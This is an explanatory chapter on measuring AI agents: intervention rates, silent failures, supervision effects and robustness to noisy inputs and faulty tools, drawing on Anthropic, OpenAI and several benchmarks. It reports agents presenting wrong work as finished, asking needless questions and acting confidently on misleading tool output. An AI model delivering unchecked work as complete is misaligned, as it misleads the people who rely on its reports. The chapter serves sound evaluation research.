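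Interventions are harder to count in ordinary work than in a benchmark, because ordinary work often has no clear moment of handover after which any help counts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a typical session has around four turns, and that the user makes about 70% of the decisions about what to do while Claude makes about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. If every message after the first counted as an intervention, the typical session would have about three. Some of those messages correct a mistake, but others give the agent the next piece of work.

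### Per task, per step, per hour or per session

Evaluators who agree on what counts as an intervention can still report very different rates. Suppose the invoice agent handles 100 invoices and the clerk intervenes once on each of 20. The agent takes eight actions and six minutes per invoice, and the clerk gives it ten invoices per session.

| Unit | Intervention rate | What would lower the rate without reducing the clerk's work |
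|---|---|---|
| Task | 20 in 100, or 20% | Splitting each invoice into several smaller tasks |
| Step | 20 in 800, or 2.5% | An agent that uses more actions for the same job |
| Hour of agent time | 20 in 10 hours, or 2 per hour | A slower agent |
| Session | 20 in 10 sessions, or 2 per session | Fewer invoices per session |

An hourly rate is especially awkward for comparing models. If a new model does the same work twice as fast and needs help on the same 20 invoices, its rate doubles to four per hour. The share of tasks needing intervention doesn't show how much help each task took, since a task on which the clerk intervened five times counts the same as one that needed a single brief answer. As with completion rates, publishing the underlying counts helps.

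The choice of unit can reverse a trend, because a complex task can need more help in total than a simple one while a smaller share of its tool calls involve a person. In Claude Code, people interrupted more often as tasks became more complex. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give the agent more freedom. Both percentages are probably too high, because Claude, which classified the tool calls, sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

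### A hundred invoices

The intervention rate doesn't count errors that nobody catches. Suppose the 100 invoices end as shown below. All numbers in this example are invented. An intervention takes the clerk six minutes, and if the agent still fails, the clerk needs ten more minutes to finish the job. A silent failure is a wrong outcome that the agent delivers as finished and nobody catches. It takes 45 minutes to trace and repair later, when the company may already have paid the supplier.

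| Result | Tasks | Clerk's minutes per task | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, unaided | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Right after help | 15 | 6 | 90 |
| Wrong despite help | 5 | 16 | 80 |
| Wrong and unnoticed | 10 | 45 | 450 |
| **All** | **100** | | **620** |

The completion rate is 85%, including tasks the agent finished with help. The unaided completion rate, the share of all tasks completed correctly without intervention, is 70%. The intervention rate is 20%. Silent failures make up 10% of tasks and take up nearly three-quarters of the clerk's time, but they are not included in the intervention rate.

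Now suppose the developer changes the agent so that it asks for help on six of the ten tasks where its errors had gone unnoticed, and with the clerk's answers it gets all six right. The intervention rate rises from 20% to 26%. The clerk spends 36 more minutes helping but 270 fewer minutes on repairs, so the clerk's total time falls from 620 minutes to 386. A manager who judged the two versions by intervention rate would choose the original, which takes over 60% more of the clerk's time.

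A company can count interventions from its logs as they happen, but to count silent failures, somebody has to check work that appeared to be finished. In a benchmark, the grader does this on every run. A company would have to review a random sample of the invoices that went through without help. Without that review, it may not know how many duplicate debts are in its ledger, even if it knows its intervention rate precisely.

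### When a question is worth asking

An agent that asks more often attempts fewer tasks alone and should make fewer errors on those it does. To weigh this tradeoff, suppose that in 12 of the original 20 interventions the clerk answered a question from the agent, and in the other eight the clerk noticed a problem and stopped the agent. The table compares that agent with three variants. The first never asks, so the 12 tasks on which it needed an answer become silent failures. The last asks about another 40 tasks, which catches the four remaining errors.

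| Agent | Tasks with an intervention | Finished alone | Wrong among those | Completion rate | Clerk's minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 8 | 92 | 22 | 76% | 1,058 |
| Original | 20 | 80 | 10 | 85% | 620 |
| Asks on six more | 26 | 74 | 4 | 91% | 386 |
| Asks on 46 more | 66 | 34 | 0 | 95% | 446 |

The agent with the lowest intervention rate takes up the most of the clerk's time. The most cautious agent makes no silent errors, but it takes up an hour more of the clerk's time than the version that asks about six extra tasks, because 36 of its last 40 questions are about invoices it would have handled correctly anyway.

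If help always works, a question costs six minutes and saves 45 minutes whenever the agent would otherwise have failed silently. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

chance of a silent failure > minutes per intervention / minutes per silent failure

With these figures the threshold is 6/45, or about 13%. The last 40 questions fall below it, because only four of those tasks (10%) would have gone wrong. But the threshold depends on the kind of work. If each silent failure took 450 minutes to sort out, perhaps because the money had gone to a fraudster, the threshold would be 1.3% and all 40 questions would be worth asking.

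The calculation ignores delay. An agent that asks a question at two in the morning may wait until the clerk arrives, which is harmless for an invoice due next month but not for a website that has just gone down. An agent also has to recognise which of its tasks are likely to fail. In Princeton's reliability tests, most agents' stated confidence was a poor guide to which customer-service tasks they would fail.

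Real agents seem to ask more questions when tasks are harder. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and its stops increased faster than people's interruptions did. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. To check whether the questions were needed, an evaluator could rerun the tasks with questions switched off and count how many runs fail. If nearly all succeed, the questions were unnecessary.

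The unaided completion rate can't replace the silent failure rate, because it falls when an agent asks needless questions but not when it fails to ask for help it needs. The rate is 70% for the first three agents in the table, even though one takes up nearly three times as much of the clerk's time as another. It falls to 34% for the fourth, because each needless question turns an unaided success into an aided one.

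### OpenAI's researchers and their agents

The largest AI companies now publish figures on how much help their own staff give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described an "agentic classifier", an AI system that judged whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need to do them, not by how long the agent ran. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several of these groups. Over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one intervention.

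OpenAI included only tasks for which it could find a ground truth, and left out those whose outcome the classifier was unsure about. It also dropped any graph point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. These precautions are reasonable, but they probably favour work with a clear result, such as code that either runs or doesn't, over work such as choosing a research direction. An error that left no trace in the records the classifier examined would have counted as a success.

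The finding about interventions is easy to misread because its denominator is successful tasks. The investor Tunguz took it to mean that more than half of *all* four-to-eight-hour tasks need intervention, and derived an "autonomous yield" of about 50%. By that reckoning, two overnight shifts of agent work would produce one shift's worth of finished output. But tasks that fail belong in the calculation as well:

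unaided completion rate = success rate × share of successes without help

If an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks and half of those successes involve help, its unaided completion rate is 30%. For the 100 invoices, 70 of the 85 successes (82%) were unaided, so the unaided completion rate was 70%.

Another common mistake is to assume that every intervention was necessary. OpenAI wrote that successful tasks "involved" interventions, but Help Net Security changed this to "required" in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI does say that agents still need a lot of steering, especially on complex work. But a researcher may also interrupt out of impatience when the task might have succeeded anyway, so the number of interventions doesn't show how many were necessary.

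OpenAI's next report, in November, gave unaided completion rates directly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) sets out the estimates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Even the October figure for the longer tasks is well below Tunguz's 50%. OpenAI had updated its method by then, though, so the two reports aren't strictly comparable.

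The rate for the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, but OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the agents did not necessarily become twice as capable. Such a change could have a large effect, because between 1 August and 18 October the estimated unaided success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If a researcher delegated only those two kinds of work, and the share of monitoring rose from 30% to 70%, the average would go from 41% to 63% with no change in the agent. OpenAI's September report noted a marked increase since January in the use of agents to monitor runs. That shift probably explains some of the improvement, but better models must have contributed too, since success rates also rose in the earlier data.

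The November figures also don't show what happened to the other 54% of two-to-four-hour tasks. The agents were already saving a lot of time if most of these tasks succeeded after a short answer from the researcher, but if many failed silently, researchers may have spent the saved hours looking for errors.

Anthropic's best-known figure for the same kind of work is its estimate that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). To lead a task, Claude has to complete most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, so a task may count even if the supervisor corrected something along the way. Anthropic also weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Comparing this 26% with OpenAI's 46% therefore doesn't show which company's agents need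 less help.

### How the supervisor changes the rate

Anthropic's February study found both a fall and a rise in how often people step in. The fall was among the company's own staff, whose average number of interventions per Claude Code session dropped from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. This suggests that staff hadn't merely stopped paying attention, since success on hard tasks would then probably have stayed level or fallen. However, Claude judged both the difficulty and the success of these sessions, and staff may also have changed how they divided their work into sessions.

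Among Claude Code users overall, those who had used it for about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of sessions in which users let the agent act without any approvals rose from about 20% to over 40%.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. New users read and approve each action before it happens, so they seldom have reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. They would therefore appear to give less help than new users if an evaluator counted approvals, but more if the evaluator counted interruptions.

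Differences in turn length also complicate the comparison. In Anthropic's June study, each message from a novice set off about five actions by Claude, and each message from an expert about 12. If new and experienced users differ to the same degree, new users, who interrupt 5% of turns, would interrupt about once per 100 actions. Experienced users, who interrupt 9% of turns, would interrupt slightly less, about 0.75 times per 100 actions. This comparison is rough because the June study rated people's knowledge of the task, while the February study counted how often they had used the tool.

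Several things other than the agent can therefore move an intervention rate:

- **Habit.** A person who is used to approving every action may carry on doing so long after it has stopped being useful, and a product's default settings encourage this.
- **Trust.** Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of Claude Code's longest turns (the top 0.1%) nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth and did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product all played a part.
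- **Choice of task.** The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic's likely reasons are that the number of users doubled by mid-February and that people came back from holiday and replaced their hobby projects with more narrowly defined work.
- **Inattention.** More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers now average daily peaks of at least four agents running at once, according to The Rundown AI. A person watching four agents will miss things that the same person would have caught while watching one.

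Inattention is the most dangerous of these because it makes the intervention rate look better. In the invoice test, the clerk noticed a problem and stopped the original agent on eight tasks. If the clerk stops watching and all eight become silent failures, the intervention rate drops from 20% to 12%, but the completion rate also falls from 85% to 79%, and the time spent on help and repairs rises from 620 minutes to 912.

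The supervisor's skill also affects whether an intervention works. Anthropic's June study looked at sessions that had run into trouble, such as an error or a failed test. On similar kinds of work, 4% of novices' troubled sessions and 15% of experts' ended in verified success, meaning success backed by hard evidence such as passing tests. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without any code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The 15 invoices that ended up correct after the clerk's help, and the five that didn't, therefore reflect both the agent's and this particular clerk's work, and a new clerk might have rescued only eight.

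To compare two agents, an evaluator should give them the same tasks and assign supervisors at random, without telling the supervisors which agent they have. Written instructions should state when supervisors may step in and how much they may tell the agent. For example, the clerk might answer any question about company policy but never point out a duplicate that the agent has missed. Some runs without help would show how much the interventions help. If the agent completes 70% of tasks in those runs and 85% with a clerk present, the help adds 15 percentage points, regardless of the number of interventions.

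### The lesson of driverless cars

Long before language-model agents existed, California tried to measure how much self-driving cars needed human help by requiring the companies testing them to report their disengagements each year. A disengagement was any time the self-driving mode switched off because the technology had failed, or the test driver had to take control for safety. Journalists and investors routinely divided miles driven by disengagements and ranked the companies by the result.

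The ranking was unreliable for much the same reasons that an agent's intervention rate is. Companies chose where to test, and a mile on an empty suburban road is far easier than a mile in the centre of San Francisco. They also had to judge which takeovers had been necessary for safety. A company could improve its figure by telling drivers to wait a little longer before taking the wheel, which might make the test more dangerous.

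The reports also left out a lot of driving. The California DMV, the state's motor vehicle department, notes that they excluded simulation and cars below Level 3, the lowest level at which the car drives itself under some conditions. Permit holders logged more than nine million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, but companies did not have to report disengagements in services that had moved from testing to deployment. This could penalise the most advanced company. For example, it might have 20 disengagements in a million miles of deployed service, and 50 in 100,000 test miles on difficult new streets. It would report one disengagement per 2,000 miles, although the rate for all its driving is about one per 15,700. A rival with a worse car could report a better figure by testing on an easy route.

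California's DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with measures that give "a more precise picture of safety-relevant events". The proposal also covered the notices that police issue when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The DMV updated its rules on 28 April 2026, and a background paper for the California State Assembly (2026) calls this the most significant change since the state first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018. The new reporting requirements focus on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*.

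These measures count events on the road, such as hard braking, so they depend much less on how readily a test driver takes the wheel. A company could keep similar counts for its invoice agent, such as reversed entries, recalled payments, and tasks on which the agent got stuck. The totals would still depend on which invoices the agent received, just as hard braking depends on where a car drives. A duplicate payment would also be counted only after somebody found it.

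## Messy inputs: measuring the drop from clean conditions

An agent that handles tidy invoices without help may need help with many untidy ones, so a test on tidy inputs can overstate how much work it will do unaided. Benchmark tasks tend to be tidier than real work because their builders remove ambiguities and errors that would make grading unfair. Real inputs are often incomplete, contradictory, badly formatted, partly irrelevant or wrong. An evaluator can measure the effect of these flaws by adding them to clean tasks and counting how many more fail.

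### Where the mess comes in

| Where it enters | Kinds of mess | Examples from the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Vague, contradictory or changing instructions | The clerk writes "sort out the filter invoice" when there are two, or asks for payment today and later says to wait |
| Data | Poor scans, duplicates, missing fields, stale records | The scan is crooked, its delivery number is cut off, and the purchase order shows last year's price |
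| Tools | Timeouts, partial or wrong results | The ledger search times out, or returns only the ten newest entries and leaves out invoice 3382 |
| Surroundings | Changed formats, irrelevant material | A software update renames the ledger's delivery field, and the mailbox is full of newsletters |

An agent can ask the clerk about a vague request, check a bad scan against another record or repeat a search that timed out, but only if it notices the problem. An error message is easy to notice, but a ledger search that omits one invoice without an error looks like a successful search.

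The categories overlap because most data reach an agent through its tools. If an evaluator edits the result of a ledger search to imitate a faulty tool, the agent gets the same result it would get if the ledger were out of date.

### Running the same tasks clean and perturbed

A perturbation is a controlled change to a task's inputs, tools or wording. The evaluator runs each task in its clean form and again with the perturbation, keeping the model, scaffold, budget and grader the same. If the clean and messy tasks were different, a lower score on the messy ones might only mean that they were harder to begin with.

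The perturbed task must still be solvable, or the evaluator learns nothing about the agent when it fails. An evaluator can blur the delivery number on the scan if the supplier's earlier email also contains it. If the scan was the only source, the agent should ask the supplier for the number, and the evaluator has to change the ground truth to match. Writing a reference solution for the perturbed version would help the evaluator notice this.

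Suppose an agent completes 70 of 100 clean tasks and 60 of the same tasks when perturbed. It passes 56 tasks in both forms, 14 only when clean and four only when perturbed. The formula for paired results gives a drop of 10 points, give or take 8. The four gains are probably chance, so some of the 14 losses may be too. Running the clean tasks twice shows how many results change by chance.

Evaluators can report the drop as a difference in percentage points or as the ratio of the completion rate under perturbed conditions to the rate under clean conditions. The Princeton study's robustness scores are ratios of this kind.

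The ratio can mislead when the clean score is low. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% and one that falls from 8% to 6% both have a ratio of 0.75, but the first loses 20 tasks in every 100 and the second loses two. The second agent's ratio is also much less certain. On a test of 100 tasks, one more success under perturbation would raise it from 0.75 to 0.875, but would raise the first agent's only to about 0.76. The difference between the clean and perturbed scores can understate fragility when the clean score is low, because an agent that completes 8% of clean tasks can't lose more than eight points.

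The benchmark in *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 437 tasks in tool use, data analysis and online research, many adapted from requests on sites such as GitHub, Reddit and Kaggle. For subsets of these tasks, the researchers compared the usual messy version with a tidier one.

| Difficulty | Model | Tidy version | Messy version | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key facts buried in files | GPT-5 | 61.7% | 49.6% | 12 points | 0.80 |
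| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.3% | 18.7% | 15 points | 0.56 |
| Agent must find the right tool | GPT-5 | 53.6% | 46.8% | 7 points | 0.87 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.3% | 26.9% | 6 points | 0.81 |
| Request contains false memories | GPT-5 | 48.1% | 40.7% | 7 points | 0.85 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.8% | 25.0% | 3 points | 0.90 |

When key facts were buried in files, GPT-5 and Gemini lost a similar number of points, but GPT-5 kept 80% of its score and Gemini only 56%. When the agent had to find its own tools, Gemini lost slightly fewer points than GPT-5 but kept a smaller share of its score. Evaluators should publish both the points lost and the share kept, because the two measures give different impressions of which model copes better.

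The first two comparisons also change the amount of work, because the evaluator gives the agent the fact or tool in the tidy version, while the agent has to look for it in the messy one. Part of the drop therefore comes from the added search, which would be necessary even if every file were in order.

### AgentNoiseBench

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, tested 24 models with perturbations based on real use. The researchers, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan and two universities, hand-labelled problems in a large set of logs of people using agents, counted each kind, and kept those that were both common and damaging.

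The five kinds of user noise were ambiguous instructions, contradictory instructions, irrelevant detail, drifting off topic, and questions that probe the agent's limits. The five kinds of tool noise were failed calls, incomplete results, wrong facts, misleading content, and irrelevant detail. In one example, a customer asks how many suitcases a reservation allows, and the clean tool result lists one. The noisy versions return a "service unavailable" error, leave out some fields, change the allowance to three, add a note that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra bags free, or bury the answer in system data.

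A language model writes the perturbations by following a prompt. The researchers revised the prompt repeatedly to do as much damage as possible to a strong reference agent, for which they give OpenAI's o3 as an example:

best noise prompt = the prompt that lowers the reference agent's performance most, provided the task stays solvable

They then kept the prompt unchanged for every model, so no model faced noise tailored to its own weaknesses. Some kinds of noise make it harder to guarantee that a task can still be solved. For example, when the tool reports three suitcases instead of one, the agent can answer correctly only if a second call or another record gives the true number.

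The tests used a quarter of the tasks in τ²-bench and in VitaBench, and questions that require searching for several facts. VitaBench covers food delivery, in-store services and travel. Each task had four runs. The table shows average success rates for some models and for all the set-ups listed in the paper, which include several models with and without extended reasoning.

| Model | τ²-bench: clean | Tool noise | User noise | VitaBench: clean | Tool noise | User noise |
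|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-Max (reasoning) | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (reasoning) | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| o3 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| **Average of all set-ups** | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

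Wang and colleagues report an average drop of 20.8% of the clean score. Noise also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3-Max had the best clean score on τ²-bench, but GPT-5.2 did better once the tools became unreliable. o3, the example reference agent, lost less than most models, so the noise does not seem to exploit its particular quirks.

The paper concludes that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. Its explanation is that a model can often guess what a confused user meant, but has no other evidence about the state of a database when the tool that reads it fails. That conclusion fits the τ²-bench results, where tool noise lowered scores by 22 points on average and user noise lowered them by about 7, but on VitaBench the two drops were nearly the same.

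The main results only partly support another conclusion, that reasoning ability gives little protection against noise because reasoning models tend to treat it as a meaningful clue and build an elaborate explanation around it. With tool noise on τ²-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 78% of its clean score with reasoning on and 68% with it off, and GLM-4.6 showed a similar gap.

For most models, noise in the middle of a run did more damage than noise at the start or end. The researchers suggest that an agent is cautious at the start and has few choices left at the end, but in the middle it acts confidently on what it has gathered. For the invoice agent, a wrong result from the ledger search would therefore probably do more harm than a confusing first email.

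The scores above measure outcomes only. Wang and colleagues also define a stricter score that requires a sound transcript:

strict success = correct outcome (0 or 1) × every step valid (0 or 1)

Suppose a misleading note tells the invoice agent that the supplier always sends each invoice twice. The agent files the scan as a duplicate without checking the ledger. The outcome is correct, but the agent would have done the same with an invoice for a genuine second delivery, so the strict score is 0. Strict scoring excludes lucky successes, but it also fails an agent that believes the note at first, then checks the ledger and corrects itself. Recovering from bad information is much of what a robust agent has to do.

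The paper's breakdown by kind of noise is less reliable than its main results. GPT-5.2's clean score on delivery tasks is 51.0% in one table and 62.1% in another. On airline tasks, four of its five scores under tool noise exactly match its scores under user noise. On retail tasks, ambiguity lowered every listed model's score more than any other kind of user noise did, although the paper describes ambiguity as fairly harmless.

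### Faults at random

Other researchers have used simpler disturbances whose frequency they could set directly. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) varied both the request and the tools on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The changes to the request began with synonyms, new date formats and reordered conditions, then added distractions, paraphrases and corrections partway through. The grader checked the final records.

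With the heavier rewording, Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1%, which is 14 more failures in 160 runs. When the only problem was one type of tool fault, agents completed 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with partial results and 93.75% with rate limits, where a service refuses calls because it has received too many. Agents sometimes gave up after a rate limit when they should have waited. But each condition had only 80 runs, so the gap between timeouts and rate limits is four runs.

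Gupta also compared two scaffolds. A simple one that alternates between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults. A more elaborate one, which makes the model reflect on its failures, recovered from 35 of 52 and used more extra tool calls per fault. The tasks were easy and both models are now old, so these results are better evidence that the scaffold matters than of how current agents would perform.

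*Claw-Eval*, by Ye and colleagues, added faults only to tool calls. At the highest setting, each call had a 60% chance of a fault. Of these faults, 35% were rate limits, 35% server errors and 30% delays of two to four seconds. Three models each attempted 161 office-style tasks three times. As faults became more common, the share of tasks with at least one success barely changed, but the share with three successes fell by up to 24 percentage points.

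Claude Opus 4.6 held up best. It passed all three runs on 70.8% of tasks without faults and on 56.5% at the highest fault setting. The share of tasks it passed at least once fell less, from about 81% to 77%. Some of the drop in consistency may come from the scoring, which credits each run for recovering from errors as well as for completing the task.

Xi and colleagues introduce most of the mess through the data and the request. Their data-analysis tasks supply raw files that the agent has to clean, whereas earlier benchmarks often supplied data that was already clean. Cleaning caused more failures than the analysis that followed. In one run, an agent threw out records with missing values without first examining the data and ended up with an empty table. GPT-5 had the best overall score of the 15 models tested, 46.2% averaged over three runs.

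### Why two studies disagree about faulty tools

Two studies roughly agree on how much messy user input hurts agents, but disagree about tool problems. In Princeton's reliability tests, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents kept 97% of their normal completion rate on average when tools failed, while agents in AgentNoiseBench kept only 66% under tool noise on τ²-bench. Agents kept 86% of their normal rate when requests were reworded in the Princeton tests, and 89% under AgentNoiseBench's user noise.

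In AgentNoiseBench, failed calls did more damage than misleading results, even though a plain "service unavailable" message doesn't deceive the agent. On retail tasks, GPT-5.2 completed 73.2% under clean conditions, 54.5% with misleading content, 49.9% with wrong facts and 34.8% with failed calls. Deception therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason these results differ from Princeton's, although Princeton's faults were random and AgentNoiseBench's noise was designed to do harm.

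A better explanation is how often the agent encounters a fault and whether retrying clears it. Princeton's software retried most interrupted calls, so only about 2% of calls returned an error to the agent. In Claw-Eval, about 14% of calls return an error when the fault rate is 20%, and 42% when it is 60%. Each retry has a fresh chance of working.

Suppose a run needs ten successful calls, and the agent gives up on a call after three errors in a row. If each attempt has a 14% chance of an error, all ten calls eventually succeed in 97% of runs. If the chance is 42%, that falls to 46% of runs, but allowing up five attempts per call would raise it to 88%. A few attempts per call are enough when faults are occasional, but the result depends heavily on when the agent gives up if faults are frequent. If a fault never clears, the agent has to find another route or report the problem.

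The two results are compatible if AgentNoiseBench's failures were much more frequent than Princeton's or tended to persist when the agent tried again. An evaluator could test this by running the same failures in two versions, one that clears on the second call and one that never clears. Until then, neither figure is a general measure of how well agents cope with faulty tools. Rabanser and colleagues warn that their disturbances cover only some of the changes agents meet in practice.

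The newest models they tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are also the newest in any of these studies. The size of the drop could be quite different for the GPT-6 generation.

### METR's messiness ratings

An evaluator can also rate tasks for the mess they already contain, instead of adding it. METR did this in its 2025 research on time horizons, using 16 yes-or-no properties, such as whether the surroundings change while the agent works, whether it can make an irreversible mistake, and whether it has to seek out information. METR's idea of messiness is therefore broader than messy inputs. A task with tidy files can still count as messy because the agent gets no feedback on whether its work is correct.

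Agents succeeded less often on messier tasks, even after METR allowed for task length. But they were improving at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, which is evidence that progress hasn't been confined to tidy ones. The average task had only about three of the 16 properties METR used to rate messiness, and none had more than eight, so the ratings can't show how agents would do on the messiest real jobs.

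Ratings also can't show that the mess caused the failures. Messier tasks may be harder for agents because they need rarer knowledge or more judgement. Paired tests avoid this problem because the clean and perturbed versions need the same knowledge, but these tests cover only the kinds of mess an evaluator knows how to add.

### Whether artificial mess resembles the real kind

The main objection to all these experiments is that mess made for a test may not resemble the mess in real work. An agent could learn to handle randomly injected server errors and still fail when a supplier sends two invoices in one file.

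Some of the tests address this by starting from real material. Wang and colleagues took their types of noise from usage logs, and Xi and colleagues used questions people had posted online from faulty memory. Training results offer weaker support. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) added noise to up to half of a model's practice runs and made it harsher as the model adapted. On noisy airline tasks, Qwen3-32B scored 46.0% after this training and 39.0% after similar training without noise. The model also improved on clean benchmarks, so it had learned more than how to spot the injected errors. However, some of the same researchers built AgentNoiseBench, which supplied the noisy test, and training and testing used similar kinds of noise. A gain on a company's own untidy records would be much stronger evidence.

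A test can also use realistic kinds of noise in unrealistic amounts. AgentNoiseBench took its kinds of noise from logs, but optimised the noise itself to harm performance. Its average drop of 20.8% is therefore evidence that agents have weaknesses, but a poor forecast of how many tasks will fail in ordinary use.

Real problems also tend to occur together. When a supplier changes its software, the layout, field names and invoice numbers may all change at once, and an outage can disable several tools for an hour. Claw-Eval's faults are independent of each other, so a quick retry helps far more than it would in an outage. In Gupta's tests, success fell to 84.0% when rewording and tool faults occurred together. Wang and colleagues still want to model combined noise and intermittent failures, among other things.

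Tests that give the evaluator more control may be less like real work. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses a grid game in which the agent collects keys and leaves through a door. The evaluator can adjust how much of the map the agent sees, how often its moves fail and when the rules change. With all the disturbances on, GPT-5.2 won 48% of games on the smallest grid and 26% on the largest, where the smaller GPT-5 mini won 30%. With 50 games per grid size, the gap between the two models is only two wins. Even a clear result in this game would be weak evidence of how either model handles a messy work document, such as a crooked scan.

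A company can reduce the problem by measuring its own mess. Suppose the invoice agent completes 85% of clean tasks. Crooked scans affect 15% of the company's invoices and lower the completion rate by 20 points, new layouts affect 5% and lower it by 40 points, and ledger timeouts affect 10% and lower it by 5 points. If no invoice has more than one of these problems, the expected loss is

0.15 × 20 + 0.05 × 40 + 0.10 × 5 = 5.5 points

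The forecast is then about 80%. The company can check it by running the agent on a random sample of invoices as they arrived. If the agent completes 78% of them, the perturbations imitated the real mess reasonably well. If it completes only 60%, the real invoices contain problems, or combinations of problems, that the perturbations missed.

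## Testing agents on real work

A random sample of invoices, taken as they arrived, has no answer key. Whoever writes a benchmark task decides the correct outcome in advance, but for a real invoice the evaluator has to establish it from what staff did, what happened later, or a reviewer's judgment.

| Method | What happens | Ground truth | When it arrives | Cases that drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
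| Replay | The agent works through past cases, with the records restored to how they stood on the day | What staff did, with any later corrections | It is already on file | Cases that staff abandoned or never settled |
| Parallel running | The agent gets each new case when staff do, but its actions go to a log | What staff do with the same case | Hours or days later | Cases that depend on somebody answering the agent |
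| Limited live trial | The agent handles some new cases for real | Complaints, reversed entries, time to finish | Weeks or months later | Cases that staff keep for themselves; errors nobody has found yet |
| Sampling live work | Experts grade a random sample of the agent's cases | The experts' judgement | As soon as they have graded it | Tasks abandoned before there was a result |

Replay is the easiest method to repeat, because the same past invoices can test every new model. The restored records must contain nothing from after the invoice arrived. If the mailbox still holds the supplier's apology for billing twice, the agent can read the answer there. The clerk's entry may also be wrong, so a reviewer should examine any disagreement between the two before counting it against the agent. The reviewer should also check some cases where they agree, since both may have missed the same duplicate.

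Leaving out unsettled cases can make a replay score too high. Suppose the company has 1,000 invoices from last year, 100 of which ended in disputes that nobody resolved, and the agent gets 85% of the other 900 right. Its completion rate on all 1,000 could be from 76.5%, if it would fail every dispute, to 86.5%, if it would handle them all correctly. The lower end is more likely, because disputes are probably hard for agents as well as for clerks.

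In parallel running, often called shadow mode, the answer can't leak from later records because nobody knows it yet. The clerk must finish the case without seeing the agent's proposal so that the ground truth stays independent of the agent. The method works poorly for long tasks because the agent can't interact with anyone. For example, if it writes a question to the supplier, the question is logged instead of sent, so no reply comes.

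A live trial removes that limit, but the company should choose at random which invoices the agent gets. Suppose the agent completes 90% of easy invoices and 40% of hard ones, and 30% of all invoices are hard. It would complete 75% of a random share. If clerks keep most of the hard ones, so that only 5% of the agent's invoices are hard, its completion rate rises to 87.5%. The rate also rises if a clerk takes over a difficult invoice halfway through and it is logged as the clerk's, so the company should count each invoice under whoever received it first.

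A live trial needs many invoices, because each one goes to either the agent or a clerk and the results can't be paired. The company would need about 1,500 invoices for the agent and another 1,500 for the clerks to have an 80% chance of telling a 3% error rate from a 5% one. At 1,000 invoices a month, the trial would take three months.

Errors also take time to surface. If 10% of the agent's entries are wrong and half of those errors are discovered within a month, a manager who checks after a month will see an error rate of 5%. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a healthcare team whose agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approval. The team learns of mistakes only through consequences such as financial losses or delays to patients' approvals.

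Sampling live work gives an answer sooner. In Pan and colleagues' interviews, every team that used a model as a judge combined it with human review. The judge gives each response a confidence score, and experts review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

Suppose the judge flags 150 of 1,000 invoices as doubtful, and experts find 60 of those wrong. They also check 85 of the other 850 and find three errors, which suggests about 30 errors among the 850. The agent's error rate is then about 9%, but counting only the errors among the flagged invoices would have given 6%. Because the estimate of 30 is based on only three errors, the actual number could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 84.

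The random sample should come from all the tasks the agent received. Sampling only finished results misses cases where an employee gave up after the agent's fourth question and did the job by hand.

### How companies check their agents

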